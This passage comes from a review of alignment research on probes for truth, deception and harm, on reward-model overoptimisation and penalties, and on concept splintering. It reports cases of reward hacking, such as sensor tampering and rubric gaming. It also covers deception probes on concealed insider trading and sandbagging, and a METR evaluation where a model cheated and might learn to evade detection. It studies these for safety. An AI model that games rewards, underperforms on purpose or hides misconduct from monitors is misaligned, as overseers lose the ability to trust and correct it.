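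| Llama model | True-False, linear probe | True-False, neural probe | True-False, P(True) | MMLU, neural probe | MMLU, P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | −0.49 | −0.45 | −0.71 | −1.30 | −1.76 |
| 8B | −0.46 | −0.43 | −0.64 | −1.76 | −1.95 |
| 70B | −0.98 | −1.53 | −0.37 | −5.30 | −0.92 |

These slopes can't be fully standardised. They may be percentage points of AUC lost per unit of perplexity, but that is a guess based on their rough size.

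The perplexity scale affects the conclusions. Suppose typos double the perplexity of two topics and lower the AUC of each by 10 points. A topic that starts at a perplexity of 6 loses 1.67 points per unit of perplexity, while one that starts at 20 loses only 0.5, even though their AUC fell by the same amount. Haller and colleagues were surprised that familiar topics were not necessarily more robust. US history, with an average perplexity of 6.3, had a slope of −1.80, compared with −0.20 for electrical engineering, which had a perplexity of 19.3. An unstandardised slope would tend to produce this pattern even if the topics were equally robust. The history questions were also more than ten times as long, and the engineering probe started at an AUC of only 0.64, so its AUC had less room to fall.

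The result for larger models has a similar weakness. With trained probes, the 70B model had the steepest decline of the three, but with P(True) it had the shallowest on both datasets in the table. If its representation of truth had collapsed faster, one would expect a steep decline with P(True) too. The trained probes may have been worse suited to the large model. Its vectors have 8,192 numbers, twice as many as the 8B model's, so a probe can more easily overfit the same data. The researchers also considered only six layers: 16, 20, 24, 28, the eighth from last and the last. These cover the upper half of the 8B model's 32 layers but leave out most of the middle of the 70B model's 80.

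Gemma 3 4B barely declined on True-False (−0.07), but its linear probe had a slope of 0.00 on all four datasets, with a standard error of 0.00. A probe that never learned anything would give the same figures. The evidence that unusual wording weakens these representations is fairly broad, but it doesn't support ranking models by robustness.

### One direction for truth, or many

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) varied the kind of truth rather than the wording. They collected true and false definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical statements, and added two kinds of lying. In *sycophantic* lying, a model changes its answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. In the other, a prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so the user expects false statements and a true one counts as a lie.

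In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any of these had an AUC above 0.95 on new examples of the same kind. Probes trained on one of the five kinds of truth also worked well on the other four, but had an AUC of only about 0.55 on the two kinds of lying. A probe trained on the pretend-dishonest statements scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, as expected if it had learned to label true statements as lies. A single probe trained on all the kinds together did about as well on each as a probe trained on that kind alone. The model therefore has a direction that works for all of them, even though probes trained on one kind did not always transfer to the others.

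The researchers propose that general and specific directions coexist. They repeatedly trained a probe and removed the direction it found. This produced several general directions at right angles to one another, and then others that worked for only one kind of truth.

They also found a measure that closely tracks how well a probe transfers. The ordinary cosine between two probes' weights gives every dimension the same importance, even though the activations vary mostly along fewer than 100 of the 8,192 possible dimensions. The *Mahalanobis cosine* takes this into account:

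$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma\,w_B}},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations in the test data. Let $w_A=(1,3)$ and $w_B=(1,-3)$. Their ordinary cosine is −0.8, so they seem to point in nearly opposite directions. But if the activations have a variance of 100 along the first dimension and 1 along the second, with no correlation between them, the Mahalanobis cosine is $(100-9)/(100+9)\approx0.83$. The probes disagree only about a dimension in which the data hardly vary.

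Across pairs of datasets, this measure explained 98% of the variance in transfer AUC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The result is less surprising given that the formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If a probe trained on sycophantic lies ranks them almost perfectly, another probe whose scores correlate closely with the first probe's will rank them well too. The measure also requires a probe trained on the target data, and anyone with the labels to train one could test the transfer directly. It helps explain a failure after the fact, but it can't be used to predict failure on a kind of lie that nobody has labelled.

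Chat training seems to make the problem worse. Probes trained on the four non-ethical kinds of truth had an AUC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base version of the 70B model, but only 0.62 in the chat version.

Ying and colleagues then steered the smaller Llama 8B while it answered factual questions, and measured the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of a wrong one. Steering along specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while steering along the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small, multiplying the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by about 1.05 and 0.93. The test also favoured the specific directions, since most of them came from factual datasets, while the general one also included sycophancy. The sycophancy direction lowered the difference even more than the general one did.

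The researchers suggest, as one explanation, that a general direction may be just a combination of specific ones. Suppose a model represented factual falsehood along one dimension and sycophantic lying along another. A probe with weights $(1,1)$ would detect both, even though the model would have no single feature for dishonesty. The probe could still be useful for monitoring, but pushing the model along its direction would change both representations at once.

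Deception probes have a similar problem. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B's answers in role-playing scenarios and applied it to three other datasets. In two of them, a model may conceal insider trading, either in a report or when asked to confirm what it did. The third is about sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms.

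The researchers worked with the 100 *principal components*, or directions in the space of activations, that accounted for most of the variation in the role-playing data. The table's third column is for probes trained and tested on the target dataset within those components. For the fourth, a language model read examples from the two ends of each component, described the contrast, and scored how likely it was to apply elsewhere. They then trained a probe on the role-playing data using only the 19 components with the best scores.

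| Target dataset | Role-playing probe, full representation | Probe trained on the target | Role-playing probe, 19 chosen components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, report | 0.706 | 0.936 | 0.881 |
| Insider trading, confirmation | 0.874 | 0.950 | little change |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.869 | 0.662 |

The information was present in every case, so the poor results in the second column come from the probe. The components it relied on most seemed to encode surface features of the role-playing scenarios. When the researchers chose components using labels from the target datasets, 8 to 15 components were enough for a role-playing probe to perform nearly as well as a probe trained on the target. Choosing components by their descriptions, which requires no target labels, worked nearly as well for the insider-trading report but recovered only a quarter of the possible improvement on sandbagging.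 These results come from one model and one training dataset, and Yoo and Skapars did not steer the model to check that the components' descriptions were accurate.

### Harm and alarming words

A probe that detects harmful requests could be used to block them before a model answers. But the probe may be detecting alarming words instead of harm, since harmful requests tend to contain them. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes that correctly classified more than 98% of new prompts from the training datasets. Simple classifiers that counted words and short phrases did about as well, usually exceeding 95%. The probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

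Sentence structure misled the probes as well. The researchers replaced the harmful content of malicious prompts with harmless content but kept the grammar. The probes then correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these prompts as harmless. After a language model rephrased the prompts, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%.

Wang and colleagues blame the probes instead of the models, because the models classified at least 96% of prompts correctly when asked directly whether they were safe. But they ran that check on ordinary datasets of harmless and malicious prompts, which a classifier can also separate using word counts. Asking the models about the innocent rewrites and the questions with alarming words would be a stronger test.

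Probes benefit from better training data. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on 450 prompts in which harmless and harmful requests share the same alarming words. On types of prompt absent from training, the probes had an AUC of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier. These prompts serve the same purpose as the splitting cases that separate pain from a slack face.

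The probes' advantage over the text classifier shrank on prompts from other sources, where their AUC was 0.67 to 0.84 and the classifier's was 0.64. At their default cut-off, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign requests that sound harmful. They flagged only 0% to 3% of ordinary instructions, so they weren't flagging prompts indiscriminately. These rates aren't directly comparable with the 40% to 80% that Wang and colleagues found, because the harmless prompts were different and the newer study's labels came from a benchmark's moderation process.

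Tsatsos mainly asked whether a probe still works after developers train the model further. He applied each probe, unchanged, to two successors of its base model, a chat model and a *distilled* model that had learned to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probe's AUC changed by no more than about 0.05 and often rose. A rotation doesn't have to hurt a probe, because movement at right angles to the probe's weights doesn't change its score.

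The cut-off was less robust than the ranking. On the distilled models, the probes flagged 38% to 68% of the benign requests that sound harmful. A cut-off that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in the training set caught only 19% to 34% of unsafe prompts from another source. An auditor could therefore reuse the probe but would need new labelled examples to set the cut-off.

### From describing a value to acting on it

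People's values include more than truth and harm. *BACH-V* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a probe trained on abstract discussion of a value would also detect that value in a concrete event. The study covered ten values, including equality, courage and curiosity, in six open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. For example, curiosity is present but unnamed in a story about children who find a diary in an attic and spend hours working out its faded entries.

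For each value, GPT-4o wrote 400 sentences about it and 400 unrelated ones, then a short interpretation of each sentence. It also scored every token of the interpretations from 0 to 6 for relevance to the value. The researchers trained a probe at each layer to predict these scores from the activations, and kept the probe from the best layer for each value. They then averaged that probe's scores over whole texts.

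The probes transferred to descriptions of events and to written reasoning behind decisions. In both, the probe for the value involved generally gave a higher score than the other nine did. For the events, the highest score from any other probe was typically 20% to 32% below the matching probe's score, depending on the model. Ratings of the events by three newer language models also agreed closely with the probes' scores.

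It is less clear what the probes detect. The prompt required GPT-4o to name the value in the original sentences about it, and the value's name and synonyms were among the highest-scoring tokens in the interpretations. A probe could therefore learn a cluster of related words. For example, stories about courage probably contain words such as "danger" and "rescue" more often than stories about curiosity do. The main comparison, with probes for other values, rules out a general response to moral language but not a response to the vocabulary associated with each value. A text-only classifier, like the one Tsatsos used, would be a useful control.

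The steering results address whether the models use these directions. While a model read a text, the researchers added a multiple of the probe's direction to its activations. Strengthening a value made the model more likely to judge that an event was related to it and to choose the action that fitted it. Weakening the value had the opposite effects. The choices are better evidence than the judgments because the question about which action to choose did not name the value. Adding a direction associated with the word "equality" might easily lead a model to answer yes when asked whether an event concerns equality.

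Steering did not change the models' judgements of whether an abstract description was about the value. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values may act as stable reference points inside a model. A simpler explanation is that the models were already nearly certain about the abstract descriptions, whereas the researchers had removed the concrete cases on which the models were too certain. If steering adds 1 to the log-odds of a yes, a probability of 50% rises to 73%, but a probability of 99% rises only to 99.6%. The same amount of steering could therefore have a noticeable effect only on the concrete cases. A fair comparison would need abstract descriptions on which the models were undecided.

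### Giving a concept its place in advance

All these studies search for a concept after training, when it may be spread over many directions. Fraser and Wielopolski, in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, presented at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, choose the concept's place beforehand. (Their "anchor" is a position inside the network, not an observable property such as a grimace.)

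For each concept, the method needs labels for fewer than 0.1% of the training examples, or under 1,000 in a set of a million. During training, an extra term in the objective pulls the representations of the labelled examples towards a direction, or a small group of dimensions, the designers have picked. A simple penalty would be $1-x\cdot v$, where $x$ is an example's representation and $v$ is the chosen direction, both of length 1. It is 0 when the two line up and 1 when they are at right angles. The full method also normalises the activations and includes a term that keeps representations apart. The designers don't choose positions for unlabelled examples or other concepts.

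Since the designers know where the concept is, they can remove it without training a probe. To suppress it temporarily, they subtract the part of the representation that lies along $v$:

$$x'=x-(x\cdot v)\,v.$$

If $v=(1,0)$ and $x=(0.8,0.6)$, then $x'=(0,0.6)$. Deleting the weights for the chosen dimensions removes the concept permanently. In Fraser and Wielopolski's experiments, suppressing a concept had a negligible effect on features at right angles to it, and deleting the weights eliminated the concept completely.

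The experiments used *autoencoders*, networks that compress an input into a short code and then reconstruct the input from it. This setting is favourable because everything used in the reconstruction has to pass through the code. Designers can therefore control a concept by controlling its place in the code, and the reconstruction error shows what they have lost. A language model has dozens of layers and may represent the same concept several times in different forms. Ying and colleagues found five directions for truth in one layer, all at right angles to one another and all accurate across many kinds of statement. If a language model also represented an anchored concept outside the chosen dimensions, deleting those dimensions would leave the other representations intact.

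The labels also have to mark the right concept. If they came only from the general ward, training could put facial tension in the place reserved for pain, and a probe trained on the same labels would not reveal the error. But the hospital would need only a few labels, which would make it easier to collect them from splitting cases.

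## Keeping the tie under optimisation

In the tests described so far, people choose the inputs. But when a system acts to raise a learned score, its own behaviour determines which inputs the reward model judges. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) calls this a policy-induced distribution shift, where a *policy* is a system's rule for choosing actions or answers. Accuracy on the original inputs is then not enough, because the reward model's purpose is to produce a good policy.

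### Searching for the reward model's mistakes

Suppose the hospital lets its system choose treatments. The system generates $n$ plans for a patient, and a reward model picks the one with the highest predicted comfort, a method called *best-of-n* selection. The reward model ranks ordinary plans perfectly, but it gives the top score to any plan that includes a muscle relaxant, and one plan in 1,000 does.

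A random pair of plans includes a relaxant 0.2% of the time, so the reward model gets at least 99.8% of random comparisons right. The chance that best-of-n picks a relaxant is $1-0.999^n$. That is 1% for $n=10$, 14% for $n=150$, 63% for $n=1{,}000$ and 99% for $n=5{,}000$.

The reward model is the same in all four cases. A harder search finds the model's mistakes more often because overrating a plan also leads the search to select it. If the model had underrated relaxants instead, the search would have passed over them.

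### The overoptimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true reward changes as optimisation gets stronger. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this model and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised against a proxy and recorded the large model's score, which they called the gold reward.

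They measured the amount of optimisation by the *KL divergence* between the new policy $P$ and the starting policy $Q$:

$$K=\sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

It is zero if the two policies give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the new policy favours answers that used to be rare. For best-of-n, $K=\ln n-(n-1)/n$. With $d=\sqrt K$, the gold reward followed

$$R(d)=d(a-bd),$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy. Take $a=1$ and $b=0.25$. The gold reward peaks at $d=2$, where it is $2(1-0.5)=1$. There $K=4$, which corresponds to $n\approx147$. At $d=3$, or $n\approx22{,}000$, the reward has fallen to 0.75. It would return to its starting value of zero at $d=4$, which takes about 24 million answers.

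Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results of an experiment that went up to $n=60{,}000$. Reinforcement learning followed a different curve, $d(a-b\ln d)$, and needed far more KL divergence for the same improvement, so a safe distance for one method is a poor guide to a safe distance for another. Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more data, degraded less under optimisation.

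Random error alone can't explain the fall. If the proxy score is the true value plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, the true value keeps rising by half a point on average for each extra point of proxy score. Gao and colleagues therefore suspected that the proxies failed on answers unlike their training data. For example, longer answers might be better throughout the training set but stop being better at some length beyond it.

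*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning version of the 2022 curve also fits methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse, which is consistent with the finding by Lamparth and colleagues that a bias can move elsewhere when developers remove it.

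The newest work adds the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, modelled answers as having independent, normally distributed rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$. They proved that $M$ comparisons and a divergence of $K$ can raise the true reward by at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. They recommend letting $K$ grow in line with $\ln(pM)$. With 300,000 comparisons and $p=0.01$, that is about 8 nats.

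In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter model supplied between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward, while growth in proportion to $M$ explained 57.1%. Plain $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, so the exact form is less certain than the very slow growth. If peak reward is proportional to $\sqrt{\ln M}$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only about 40%.

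This theory is better at explaining why the gains stop than why the true reward falls. In the proof, the proxy is the best possible estimate of the true reward given the comparisons, and optimising a best estimate doesn't lower the true reward on average. The true reward falls only if the reward model is systematically wrong about something the search can reach, as the hospital's model is about relaxants.

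Both studies also use a large reward model as the ground truth. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this ignores any mismatch between the labels and what people actually want. In the hospital, that mismatch is the difference between the nurses' choices and the patients' pain.

### Low error and high regret

Fluri and colleagues show that low error on the training distribution does not guarantee low regret, the gap between the best achievable result and the system's own. The relaxant plans are a small example, if the designers average the error over plans as they ordinarily occur and the system is free to search for rare ones.

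A perfect fit can fail too, if the judgements mean something other than what the learner assumes. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves this for a situation with three states. These could be the states of a hospital patient, who is waiting (worth 0 an hour), having an unpleasant procedure (−1) or enjoying relief (10). Each hour that staff ask for the procedure, it starts with probability one half. It takes an hour and leads to an hour of relief, after which the patient waits again. Always asking for and finishing the procedure earns an average of 9 points every four hours, or 2.25 an hour.

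Now suppose people judge each state by what it leads to, assuming good decisions afterwards. Relative to waiting, they value the procedure at 4.5 and relief at 7.75. A learner that wrongly treats these values as immediate rewards can fit them exactly. Under the learned reward, the sensible cycle earns about 3.1 an hour, but keeping the patient in the procedure forever earns 4.5. A system that maximises the learned reward therefore keeps the patient there, which earns a true reward of −1 an hour.

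### When a KL penalty fails

Developers often try to prevent overoptimisation by keeping the system close to its starting policy. To do this, they subtract from the reward a multiple of the KL divergence between the current policy and the starting one. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the learned reward as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ is the error, and find that whether the penalty works depends on how common very large errors are. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability that it exceeds $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows.

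Suppose that under the starting policy an answer's error exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$. A new policy behaves almost exactly as before, but produces an answer with an error above $t$ with probability $1/t$. These errors add about 1 or more to the average reward, but may add nothing to the true value. The table gives the KL divergence between the two policies, and compares it with the divergence for the same change when the starting probability is $e^{-t}$.

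| Size of error, $t$ | Share of answers | KL, heavy tail ($t^{-3}$) | KL, light tail ($e^{-t}$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.082 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.013 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.0017 | 1.00 |

When the reward error is heavy-tailed, the same gain in reward takes less KL divergence from the starting policy as the errors get rarer and larger. A policy can therefore reach an arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence and be no better than the starting policy. This result does not require the error to be independent of the true value, but it shows only that such policies exist, and training may not find them.

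Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty makes the true value of the best policy grow without limit, provided that the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and that the true value has no upper limit.

Independence between the error and the true value is a strong assumption. In one of their counterexamples, the true value follows a standard normal distribution. Answers with a true value between −1 and 1 get a normally distributed error with a variance of 4, and all other answers get no error. The error has a light tail and averages zero at every true value. Yet nearly all the highest-scoring answers are mediocre ones with a large positive error, so increasingly strict selection brings the average true value back to zero.

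The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined looked light-tailed overall. Their search for high-scoring strings of text found none that raised the reward much with little KL divergence. Using the best string in 1% of answers would have added about 13 nats of divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. But optimising the proxies in the experiments by Gao and colleagues did reduce the true value, and Kwa and colleagues think the most likely reason is that real proxies' errors depend on the true value.

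### Tying the proxy to a reference policy

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define a proxy as a reward that has a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward over the situations and actions that a reference policy produces. In the hospital, the reference policy could be what staff do now. They define reward hacking as optimising the proxy in a way that yields less true reward than the reference policy.

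Let $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ be a new policy's improvements over the reference policy, in standard deviations. If the new policy never enters a situation or takes an action there that the reference policy never does, then

$$\Delta_{\text{true}}\ge\frac1r\Bigl(\Delta_{\text{proxy}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Bigr).$$

Here $\chi^2$ is another measure of how far the policy has moved. It is the average, under the new policy, of the ratio of new to old frequency for each situation and action, minus 1.

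Suppose $r=0.8$ and two policies each raise the proxy by 1.5 standard deviations. If the first has $\chi^2=4$, its true reward rises by at least $(1.5-0.6\times2)/0.8=0.375$ standard deviations. If the second has $\chi^2=9$, the bound is −0.375, so the true reward may have fallen.

The suggested remedy is to subtract a penalty proportional to $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, which penalises rare behaviour much more heavily than KL does. If staff use a relaxant in one case in 1,000 and the system uses one every time, the KL divergence is only 6.9 nats, but $\chi^2$ is 999. At $r=0.8$, the proxy would have to rise by 19 standard deviations before the theorem guaranteed any improvement. The theorem doesn't apply to a policy that uses relaxants if staff never use them.

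The usual penalty compares only the choices two policies make in each situation. Laidlaw and colleagues also compare how often each policy reaches that situation. In a diabetes-care simulator, giving slightly less insulin at every step looked like a small change but left patients with glucose levels far outside the healthy range. The two comparisons are equivalent for chatbots that give a single answer. The table shows the true reward in their five test environments. Higher is better, and the units differ between rows.

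| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | Usual KL penalty | New $\chi^2$ penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, reward hacking occurs in every environment. The results in the last two columns are somewhat optimistic, because they use the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, and a designer with only a proxy couldn't choose it that way. Staying near the reference policy also limits how much a system can improve on current practice.

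### More judges, longer checklists and fresh labels

Designers can also try to make the reward itself harder to exploit. One way is to average several reward models, in the hope that they make different mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show how far this can go. If $J$ judges have errors of equal variance and an average correlation of $\rho$, they are worth

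$$\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. With $\rho=0.5$, five judges are worth 1.7, and a hundred are worth just under 2.

Disagreement between judges can reveal an error that only some of them make, but Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone cannot reveal one that they all make, since the same scores would result if the answer really were that good. For example, five pain monitors trained on the general ward might all wrongly agree that a paralysed patient is comfortable. Detecting the mistake takes outside evidence, such as what patients report afterwards. If that evidence is noisy, its noise looks like an error shared by all the judges, and separating the two takes a second outside check whose errors are independent of the first's. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) likewise concludes that ensembles reduce reward hacking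 but don't eliminate it, since all the members may err in the same way on unfamiliar answers.

Developers increasingly replace a single overall score with a *rubric*, a list of criteria that a language model checks one by one. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues in which the rubric judge preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without the rubric preferred the original model's on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less concise and less accurate. Criteria that reward including something made up 90.2% of the rubric's weight, so adding material was a reliable way to raise the score. For example, a stock disclaimer can satisfy a criterion that requires advice to see a doctor without serving the criterion's purpose of keeping people safe.

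*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tests a low-overhead countermeasure: leaving out a random subset of the criteria at each training step. This raised the scores given by a stronger judge by up to 3% on one benchmark and 7% on another. *RubricArmor* (2026) argues for repairing the rubric before training begins, because methods that act during training leave its defects in place.

Developers can also collect new labels on the system's current answers, retrain the reward model and repeat. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues predicted that splitting the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds of reinforcement learning would add $b\,d\ln k$ to the true reward. Each doubling of the number of rounds would then add the same amount, so going from two to four would help only as much as going from one to two.

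In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with small language models. Overoptimisation tended to shrink from round to round, but for most methods the gains diminished after the third, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked much better than the alternatives.

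A large reward model again supplied the labels, so they were correct by definition. In the hospital, relabelling would bring paralysed patients into the data once the system started choosing relaxants, but nurses who judged pain by patients' faces would confirm the mistake. Wolf and colleagues therefore show what relabelling can do when the labels are right, but getting the labels right is the harder part for pain.

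### Two readings of one model

An evaluation from June 2026 shows how much can depend on what testers count as success. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The model cheated, seeking credit by means the tasks did not allow, more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup.

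| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. The highest is far outside the range METR's tasks can measure reliably, and leaving out the attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR also thinks the prompts and the wording of instructions can influence how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

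As with SWE-bench, a passing score is a functional anchor for the ability to do the work. People still had to inspect how the model earned its passes, and the result depended on their decisions. This was an evaluation, so it does not show that optimising a score in training caused the cheating.

The inspection is also an anchor. METR found it reassuring that the model's misconduct was open enough to detect, and would worry more if a later model showed much less misconduct, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. If developers train until the detector finds nothing, the result may be an honest model or one whose misconduct the detector misses.

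### Does a functional anchor resist pressure better?

There is reason to expect a tie to functional properties to hold under optimisation. Optimisation favours the easiest route to a high score, and what something does is usually harder to fake than how it looks. A language model can easily add a polite opening to an answer, but the easiest way to pass a good set of tests may be to write correct code. Yang and colleagues' results with CausalRM are consistent with this, since their reward model largely ignored a planted phrase, so adding the phrase would raise the score less.

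But Laidlaw and colleagues' environments include failures of both surface and functional anchors. In the tomato-watering task, the robot gets credit for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to have been watered. This is a surface anchor, which the robot exploits by changing what it sees. In the traffic task, the true goal is short journeys and the proxy is average speed, a functional anchor because it is part of what good traffic does. The system raises the average speed by having its cars block the motorway's entrance ramps, so traffic on the motorway moves freely while the drivers behind those cars wait indefinitely. These experiments don't compare the two kinds of anchor under equal pressure, so they can't show how much protection a functional one adds.

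Whether an anchor holds depends on whether it is easier for the system to produce what the concept describes or to produce the measurement without it. A more capable system may find shortcuts to the measurement that the designers never considered. Such shortcuts have already been available to models that write software, through flawed coding tests.

Some such route nearly always exists, because a system can intervene anywhere between the concept and the measurement, as it does when it stills the face with a relaxant. If the hospital switches to the pulse test, a drug that slows the heart, given together with the painkiller, can produce the expected drop. If it relies on what patients say afterwards, a sedative that impairs memory can improve their reports. Each of these anchors is harder to fake than the one before, but all of them end in a record of the patient's state, and something other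 than relief can produce the record. (A system able to alter the record directly would not need a drug at all.)

The hospital can get more use from a good anchor by keeping it out of the reward. It could train the system on the face and the pulse, and use patients' later reports only to check the result. The reports would then stay informative for longer, because nothing in training pushes the system to influence them. But using the reports to select systems would still make them less informative over time. If the hospital trains ten systems and keeps the one whose patients report the least pain, it is running a best-of-10 selection on the reports, which amounts to only 1.4 nats of optimisation. The amount grows each time the developers change the system and check again until it passes.

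## Acting when the properties come apart in use

A hospital that keeps patients' later reports out of its monitor's reward can use them to discover that the monitor makes errors with paralysed patients. But there are no such reports on the monitor's first night in intensive care, where the signs of pain no longer occur together as they did on the ward. The monitor still has to call a nurse, stay silent or signal uncertainty.

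### When a concept splinters

Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman use the term *model splintering* for when features and concepts that are valid in one model of the world break down in the move to another. If the breakdown makes a goal or reward invalid, they call it *value splintering*. *Concept extrapolation* means extending a concept from the old model to the new one, and *value extrapolation* means extending a value or goal in the same way.

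In *Concept Extrapolation*, Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) use death as an example. Before the twentieth century, a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain occurred together, so people could define death by the heart, which is easy to check. Then surgeons learned to replace hearts. A police robot with the old definition would arrest transplant surgeons for killing their patients. People redefined death as brain death, and they would have to redefine it again if a technology could repair brains.

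In another case, an AI's reward is the negative of the atmospheric carbon dioxide (CO₂) concentration recorded by detectors around the world. Lower readings normally mean less CO₂, but not if the AI tampers with the detectors. In that case, the AI's own optimisation causes the distribution shift. Armstrong and Gorman note that this failure can be described as a breakdown of the concept of "measured CO₂", of the link between concentration and reward, or of the link between the reward and its signal. They think all three descriptions are possible because most labels refer to bundles of correlated features.

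In Stuart Armstrong's strangest example, an AI trained on executives' decisions and their effect on the share price runs a company. It has the company make semi-sentient teddy bears, grown partly from cloned human brain tissue, and distributes prototypes at the shareholders' meeting. As the AI planned from the start, the public reacts badly, the government bans further production, and the company closes, leaving the shareholders with the only such teddies in existence. The teddies bring their owners prestige, listen to them supportively and manage their online accounts very well.

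Share price and benefit to shareholders used to move together. Now the shares are worthless, and someone has to assess whether the shareholders are better off anyway. Whether anyone should make such creatures is a moral question that few people have considered. Armstrong himself felt he needed to think and learn more, and he designed the story to produce that reaction.

Most splinterings are much less dramatic. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong told interviewer Daniel Filan that they lie on a continuum from a car in a new colour to a new theory of what exists. A concept may have one clear successor, as energy did after relativity, or several. "Temperature" now refers to a quantity in physics, but the older idea of how hot a day feels also survives in the study of how people sense heat.

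### Why values are harder to extend

Scientists dropped the idea of a vital force when they no longer needed it, and refined the idea of heat. A system that only has to predict can treat "suffering" the same way, discarding the concept if a model of nerves and hormones predicts just as well without it. A system meant to prevent suffering can't discard the concept without replacing it, because its goal would then refer to nothing. Armstrong argues that this makes values strictly harder to extend than empirical concepts. He adds that predictions can be tested against the world, but observation alone doesn't show which extension of a value is right.

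The point about discarding concepts seems correct, and it is the pointers problem again, arising after the system is in use. The point about testing applies to only part of most cases. For example, whether a paralysed patient is in pain is a fact about her, even if it is hard to establish, and the monitor has to account for muscle relaxants before anyone can usefully discuss what it should do.

Armstrong argues that people can extend values well, citing the fairly direct path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women. He concedes that the result conflicts with what the original authors wrote and intended. People who call this a success already hold the extended value, so the example is not a neutral test of how to extend values. Armstrong also expects that any method that extends values well would help AI systems cope with new situations generally, making them more capable as well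 as better aligned.

Machine-learning researchers may find these ideas familiar. One reader of Armstrong and Gorman's definitions asked how splintering differs from underspecification, where many models fit the training data equally well but behave differently elsewhere. *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*, from Armstrong's company Aligned AI, set a test for image classifiers. Koen Holtman commented there that concept extrapolation sounded like robustness to distribution shift, a field that already includes systems that notice unfamiliar inputs and ask for supervision.

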